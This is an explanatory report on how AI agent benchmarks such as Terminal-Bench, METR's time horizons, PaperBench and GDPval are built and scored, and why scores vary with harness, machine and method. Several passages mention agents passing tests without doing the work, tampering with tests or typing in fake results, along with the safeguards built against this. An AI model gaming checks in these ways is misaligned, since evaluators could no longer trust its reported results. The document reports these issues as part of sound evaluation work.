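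In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as customers in retail tasks. Compared with these participants, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company with many such customers should be especially careful about relying on a simulated score.

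## Terminal-Bench and the effect of harness and machine

In Terminal-Bench, the agent works alone, typing commands into a terminal, the text window that programmers use to control a computer. There is no simulated customer to affect the score, as there is in τ-bench, but the same model can still score very differently depending on its harness and the machine it works on.

### Tasks and their review

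*Terminal-Bench*, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, describes a benchmark of hard, realistic command-line jobs. According to the benchmark's May 2025 launch announcement, each task comes with a container, a human-verified solution, and a set of tests. The container is a sealed-off package with an operating system and the files and programs for the job. The agent gets a written instruction and works in the container until it stops, and then the tests check the result.

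One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. The agent can install a library or write its own code for the mathematics, because the tests don't require a particular method.

Outside contributors write many of the tasks. To vet them for version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers combined automatic checks, language-model judges, human reviewers and trial runs. In the trial runs, an "oracle" applies the reference solution, a leading agent attempts the task normally, and a "cheating agent" tries to pass without doing the work. Subject experts also check that the task is realistic and that the tests match the instruction.

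### From version 1.0 to 4.1

The first version had 80 tasks, and Claude Opus 4 had the top score, 43.2%, according to Terminal-Bench (2025). Some tasks were unreliable. One required downloading a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defenses against bots, so a working solution might fail the next day. Terminal-Bench (2025) gives this as a reason for version 2.0, released that November with 89 harder and more carefully checked tasks.

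Version 2.0 also had faults, which *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found in 28 of the 89 tasks. Version 2.1 fixed these in May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine tasks needed something from the internet that had changed since the release. Eight didn't provide enough computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had tests that contradicted the instruction. For example, one task asked for a query in the database language PostgreSQL, but its tests expected a different one, Spark SQL.

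The repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points. Buchanan and colleagues found that the ranking of 19 agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Individual comparisons could still reverse. In figures from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on version 2.0 with the Terminus 2 harness (62.9%) than with Anthropic's Claude Code (58.0%). On version 2.1, it scored higher with Claude Code (70.1%) than with Terminus 2 (63.8%).

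Version 2.1 is now close to saturation, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 91.4% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Version 3.0, released in July 2026, has 74 new, harder tasks, which include producing chip designs, formal proofs and music scores. The best model at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%. The new tasks also separated models better. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

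Version 3.0 also moved the tests to a separate container. The harness saves the agent's files and copies them there for grading, which blocks many ways of tampering with the tests and lets evaluators regrade old attempts after correcting a test.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 4.0 in August. They repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Of the eight, two were so easy that all the latest models always solved them, two led models to refuse, two had solutions posted publicly, and two had unresolved faults. From this version on, the first part of the version number changes when evaluators have to rerun the agents, and the second part changes when they only have to regrade saved attempts. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated tests.

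In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 60.9% on the same version, in third place behind two Claude models. On version 4.1, Snorkel AI listed an entry called Copilot Fusion first with 71.2%.

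### One model in different harnesses

GPT-5.5 has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team measured 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the team's own harness. OpenAI reported 88.0%, according to R&D World (2026), while Anthropic got about 81% with a harness called mini-SWE-agent. The highest and lowest scores are almost ten points apart, more than the gap between first and seventh place on the official leaderboard. The harness may not explain the whole difference, because the evaluators may also have used different reasoning settings and machines.

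The official leaderboard gives a cleaner comparison, since the same team ran every entry. It lists six models in both their developer's harness and Terminus 2:

| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

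Most models do a few points better in their developer's harness than in Terminus 2, but Gemini 3 Pro does eight points worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to do better than Gemini 3 Pro in Google's harness and worse in Terminus 2, though the error margins of 2.6 to 2.9 points make that less certain. GPT-5.4 mini has the largest gap in Snorkel AI's figures, scoring 66.1% in Codex CLI and 36.9% in Terminus 2.

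Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied this more systematically. They ran four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses on four benchmarks, and three of the models on two more. Every pair attempted every task four times, with the same tool permissions and resource limits, while each harness kept its own prompts, memory and ways of recovering from errors. With some extra systems and conditions, this produced 52,168 trajectories. The average scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were:

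| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.8% | 40.5% | 44.7% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 30.6% | 39.0% | 43.8% | 31.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.6% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.4% | 26.1% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

DeepAgents was the best harness for the DeepSeek model and the worst for MiniMax M3. The choice of harness had an even larger effect on 45 of the longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek beat MiniMax 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax beat DeepSeek 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode.

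### Model or harness?

Zhang and colleagues recorded whether each attempt succeeded and, separately, whether it was "clean", meaning that the agent stopped normally and left something the grader could read. An attempt can be clean but wrong, or can pass even though the agent crashed after finishing the work. The researchers did not attribute each failure to the model or the harness, although the study's subtitle is a question about which is to blame.

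They then compared each pair's share of clean attempts with what the averages would predict:

deviation = pair's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average.

Much of the trouble with finishing cleanly comes from how a particular model and harness work together on a particular kind of task. The deviations would all be about zero if each model and each harness had the same effect in every combination. But Kimi K2.7 finished cleanly 8.7 points more often than predicted in Pi CLI and 5.1 points less often in DeepAgents. The deviations also changed with the benchmark. In Codex CLI, Kimi was 17.6 points below the prediction on the SWE-bench tasks and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with very long inputs.

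An attempt can finish cleanly and still score poorly. On ClawMark, a test of office work over several simulated days, Kimi finished cleanly every time in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, it finished cleanly 53% of the time and scored 58.7. In Pi CLI, it also scored 12, and in 40.5% of attempts it said in its reasoning that it would take an action but included none in its reply. The researchers identified this as a possible cause of the low score, but those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so most of the low score must have another cause.

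### Memory limits and crashes

The same model in the same harness can score very differently. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI at 60.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the official leaderboard lists the same pair at 83.4% on version 2.1. In the audit by Buchanan and colleagues, repairing the tasks raised no agent's score by more than 12 points, so much of the 23-point gap probably comes from other differences in the set-up.

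One such difference is memory. When a program in a container uses too much, the system can kill the whole container. The attempt then counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to a correct solution. The score lost this way is

lost score = share of attempts killed × share of those that would have passed.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task specifies recommended memory and processor power. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded these amounts, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed them briefly.

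The engineers ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from strict enforcement to no limit.

The gain came mainly from agents using methods that need a lot of memory, not from preventing crashes. Raising resources from the recommended level to three times that level cut crashes by 3.7 points, but the success rate didn't clearly change, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut crashes by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise.

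On the Bayesian-network task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task favors agents that use little memory or agents that can make use of a big machine.

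Six points is large compared with the gaps between leading models. The top two entries on the official leaderboard for version 2.1 are 0.3 points apart, and Artificial Analysis' top three on version 4.0 are within 3.1 points of each other. Those evaluators' settings may not have differed as much as Anthropic's extremes, and Anthropic's own scores differed by just under 2 points between strict enforcement and moderate headroom. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points.

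Chance also affects scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard reduces this variation by running each task five times.

Evaluators can also leave out tasks that won't run, but this changes the score too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. An agent that passes 70% of 477 tasks would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

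### Time limits

If an agent runs out of time, the harness stops it, and unfinished work usually fails the tests. A slow connection to the model can therefore lower the score. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they did not measure this formally.

Version 3.0 tells agents how long they have, but models differ in how well they manage their time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set period. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. On the shortest requests, Fable 5.1 ran over in 79% of cases, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses, so it comes mostly from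 the models. These were requests and not deadlines, but a model that adjusts so little would probably time out more often when the limit is short.

Version 4.0 largely removes the problem by giving every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Its maintainers also used Anthropic's method to set memory and processor limits. They first ran the tasks with far more of both than needed, then chose limits that didn't affect scores.

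The changes helped some models more than others. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost tied, at 34.4% and 33.8%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists them at 37.3% and 44.5% on version 4.0, in the same harnesses. Fable 5 may have benefited from the extra time, the task repairs, or the removal of tasks that models refused.

### A common harness or the best one

Some evaluators run every model in one harness. The top models in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) all use Terminus 2, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra 87.27%. If the machines and settings are also the same, a difference in scores must come from the models or from chance. Such a comparison helps a developer choose a model for an existing product if the product's harness resembles the one in the test.

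The objection to a common harness is that no harness is neutral. In the Terminal-Bench results of Zhang and colleagues, an evaluator who chose DeepAgents as the common harness would rank Qwen3.6 above MiniMax M3, by 26.4% to 21.6%. With each model in its best harness, MiniMax M3 leads by 39.6% to 28.7%. OpenCode was the best compromise across their six benchmarks and stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark, but it was not the best harness for Qwen3.6.

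Other evaluators use the best harness for each model. Epoch AI argues that measuring the most advanced abilities requires using leading products such as Claude Code, though it acknowledges that this makes results harder to reproduce. Its Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists only the best-scoring harness for each model. This approach measures what a user can get from the model with good software around it, and is less likely to miss an ability because of a poor harness.

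A model's best-harness score covers only the harnesses that somebody tried. A model with ten submissions is more likely to have been paired with a harness that suits it, or to have had a lucky run, than a model with one. Part of a high score may also be due to the engineers who built the harness. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points when each uses its developer's tool and trails it by 2.2 in Terminus 2. Neither gap is large enough to settle which model is better, but publishing both results shows readers how much the order depends on the harness.

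Some newer systems don't fit into a common harness. OpenAI reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 91.9% for an "Ultra" mode that divides the work among several agents. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* combines several models in one workflow. Its Terminal-Bench score is for the whole system, which an evaluator can't move into Terminus 2 without taking it apart.

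## METR's time horizon and human working time

Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, 78.9% in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 20.6% in OSWorld 2.0. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on how hard the tasks in that suite are. They also make progress hard to track over several years, because evaluators move to a harder suite when the old one reaches saturation, and the new scores do not continue the old series. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that even within one suite, a small gain in score can correspond to a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

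METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review SWE-bench patches, proposed human working time as a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) orders tasks by how long skilled people need for them and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR chose task length because, according to its announcement of the paper, agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

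### Timing the tasks

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of METR's suite released in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three sources. Of these, 157 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a broad collection covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five come from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning. The other 66 are short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. About 85% of the tasks are private, to limit contamination.

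To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. This reduces the effect of one slow worker. If three people need 1, 2 and 12 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.9 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

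The agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a harness by trying the model on a small development set, then run it six times on each task in a larger test set. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag any run that looks like an unearned pass. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

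### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time t for each task and a record of the model's passes and failures. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

P is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the curve falls. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. If t = h, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two count as much as the step from ten hours to twenty.

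Suppose h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the model's chance of passing is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or 23%. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five. For P = 0.8, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so t is about one-fifth of h, or 24 minutes.

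Some tasks resemble each other closely, so METR sorts the 228 tasks into 79 families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random, with replacement, and refits the curve each time.

A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length could mean that the model passes each task half the time, or that it always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest. METR's results fall between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the others. Across all the tasks and models that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, 83% of the sets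 of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates the curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%.

### A faster doubling and a suite that ran out

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using a larger suite of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was wrong or agents could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

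| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | 95% interval of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

With the new tasks, early models scored lower and most recent models scored higher, which makes the growth look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven-month pace. METR also replaced the software that runs the evaluations, but this made little difference to the estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the change in the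 trend comes from the choice of tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says this upset a forecast she had made only weeks earlier. She had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She does not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But among 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, she counts 14 that Opus 4.6 solved at least sometimes and four that it solved reliably.

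By then the suite was close to saturation, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged. None of the suite's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. If a model passes most of even the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond the data, so the fitted horizon depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

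The next model, Claude Mythos 5, was harder still to measure. In June, METR gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR (2026) could not set a limit because Mythos 5 did too well, solving some tasks that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

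### The update of November 2026

METR extended its measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present tests of abilities that could speed up AI research, and in the rest of the title they describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two kinds of new task. METR estimates that some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Others are more open-ended and require judgment.

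Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. This result depends heavily on how good a design had to be to count as useful, since one that needed one more revision would count the same as a worthless one. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

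One explanation for the gap is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success and works best when a program can check the answer. This is often possible in coding and mathematics, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear. The original time-horizon tasks all have automatic scoring, so they come from the kind of work where this training helps most. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

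### Common misreadings

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. An agent that runs for 30 hours without stopping doesn't necessarily have a 30-hour horizon.

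A model's time horizon depends on its results over the whole suite, including its failures on easy tasks. It isn't the length of the longest task the model can complete, which a single lucky success would raise. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, but then describes the calculation correctly.

Evaluators cannot create a long task by combining many short ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems takes a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand.

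An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, or any particular share of jobs. The tasks come mainly from three technical fields, have clear criteria for success, and rarely involve other people.

### How reliable are the human times?

The scale depends on the human times, which are rough. In March 2026, METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For experts' estimates, the factor is four. If the true length is two hours, an estimate could easily be 40 minutes or 6 hours.

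Random errors of this kind tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Some of the tasks that appear longest do so because METR overestimated their times, so a model that passes them gets credit for harder tasks than it completed. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a correction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

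METR also uses only successful human attempts, which may cause an error in the other direction by making the recorded times too short, since people who fail would often have needed more time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong writer, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

These problems affect the trend less than the individual horizons. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons, however, could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two workers. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to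 stronger people, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest and make growth look slower than it was.

### Too few long tasks

People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 under timed conditions, and the other 26 had estimated times. Replacing those estimates with measured times is hard because hiring professionals for days at a time is expensive. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and more careful timing of the existing tasks would not remove it.

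A few tasks can therefore change a model's score substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

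Contamination could explain why a model does unusually well on public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks are mostly optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is good at in general. METR suspects that the jump simply shows how noisy the measure is when a few tasks affect it so much.

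The published intervals are wide because they already include this uncertainty, but they don't include every error in the analysis. For example, until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a term that made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Does the logistic curve fit?

A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. Real models sometimes do, and the fit can accommodate those failures only by flattening the whole curve. For a model near the top of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

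The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The two horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) notes that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon, although many users would care about it more. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

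METR also tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a collection of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's method with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two methods ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

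Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve rises in a nearly straight line over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, and most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

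This criticism is about what equal steps on METR's chart mean. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they note that the method doesn't build in the trend, because the fit doesn't use release dates. They also warn that the straight line may not continue for longer tasks. Another flat stretch would make a new model's horizon rise sharply after only a small gain in ability.

METR reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that all four matched past horizons about equally well while giving very different forecasts.

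### Clean tasks and newcomers

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but most paid work is messier. METR acknowledges this limitation and has found evidence of it. In the 2025 paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. In later work, their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

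Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this objection, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. Naam estimates that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, which implies a figure of about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon Google found.

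However, Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, because METR's own suite had stopped giving reliable results at that level. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, since everyday work includes vague or even impossible requests, which METR removes from its suite. The exact ratio therefore means little, but conversion errors alone probably don't explain a gap this large. Predictions of how much office work AI can take over will probably be much too high if they take the horizon at face value.

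METR found that horizons also differ greatly between domains, though they show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon in hours means little where the time a person needs doesn't predict whether a model succeeds. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same on a broad range of economically relevant work.

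Another objection is that METR times people who are new to each project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. A developer who has maintained the same code for years might need half an hour for a change that takes a newcomer two hours. METR acknowledges that its times are probably longer than an experienced insider would need, and advises comparing a two-hour horizon with two hours of a newcomer's work. This comparison is fair to the agent, which also starts without context, but a company whose staff know their systems well can expect an agent with an eight-hour horizon to replace less than a day of their work.

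## PaperBench, GDPval and work that no program can check

METR's automatically scored tasks leave out much of the work that people do at a computer, such as writing a consultant's report, drawing a floor plan or giving legal advice. A grader can't run the results as it can run code. A program can confirm that a report exists and that its figures add up, but not that its argument is sound or that it covers the risks the client needs to know about. Unlike a flight booking, this work also has no single correct end state to check against, since two good architects can draw different plans for the same building.

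A person or a model has to judge work that no program can check. In PaperBench, the judge is a model that answers thousands of small yes-or-no questions. In GDPval, experts choose between the agent's work and a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, people decide whether a client would accept the result.

### PaperBench's tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It has to write all the code without looking at the authors' code, and supply a script that runs the experiments. The evaluator then runs this script on a clean machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

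Running the script doesn't settle whether the agent has reproduced the paper. The new numbers will rarely match the published ones exactly, and to check a claim such as "removing this component lowers accuracy on every dataset", someone has to find the right outputs and compare them. The researchers therefore spent weeks on each paper, writing a rubric with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions and divides it into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest, called leaves, are specific enough that an expert who knows the paper should be able to check one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. Some cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper.

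Each leaf scores 1 or 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the m requirements directly below it:

s = (w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + … + w_ms_m) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m).

The weights reflect importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a paper proposes a new training method and its rubric has only three leaves. Two belong to the main experiment: the code implements the method (weight 1), and the results show that the new method beats an older one (weight 2). The third leaf is the code for a side experiment. At the top of the tree, the main experiment has weight 3 and the side experiment has weight 1.

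An agent writes correct code for both experiments, but its results don't show the improvement. The main experiment scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0)/3 = 1/3, and the whole paper scores (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1)/4 = 1/2, so the agent gets half the credit without reproducing the paper's main finding. PaperBench has no pass mark, so its score measures how much of the work an agent did, not how many papers it reproduced.

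Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so a model marks the leaves. For each leaf, it picks the ten most relevant files from the agent's code and decides whether they meet the requirement. Starace and colleagues tested this judge by comparing its marks with those they gave by hand to partial reproductions of five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the human marks on 83% of leaves on average, GPT-4o on 74%, and random guessing on 48%. The larger o1 reached 84% but cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini, which became the standard judge.

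Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially scored highest, at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%. Models other than Claude often stopped early with a message that they had finished or were stuck. With new prompts and a harness that kept agents working until time ran out, o1 rose to 24.4%, but Claude scored only 16.1%.

For a human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers. Three people started on each paper, and after a week only the best of them continued. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. This favors the people, because it compares the best of three human attempts with the average of o1's runs, and because the people could use ChatGPT and other assistants. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

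Researchers still use the benchmark, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko included three of its papers in their October 2026 study of how agents manage time. But the published scores come from models that were current in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to today's agents.

### GDPval's blind comparisons

Machine-learning papers are a narrow sample of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including lawyers, nurses and journalists, based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional delivered, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. OpenAI's results use the 220 tasks it published, which take a professional almost seven hours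 on average.

To grade a task, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the unlabeled finished products. This takes over an hour. Each model attempts each task three times, and three experts judge each attempt. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because experts might recognize a model from its output. For example, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

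The main result is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons.

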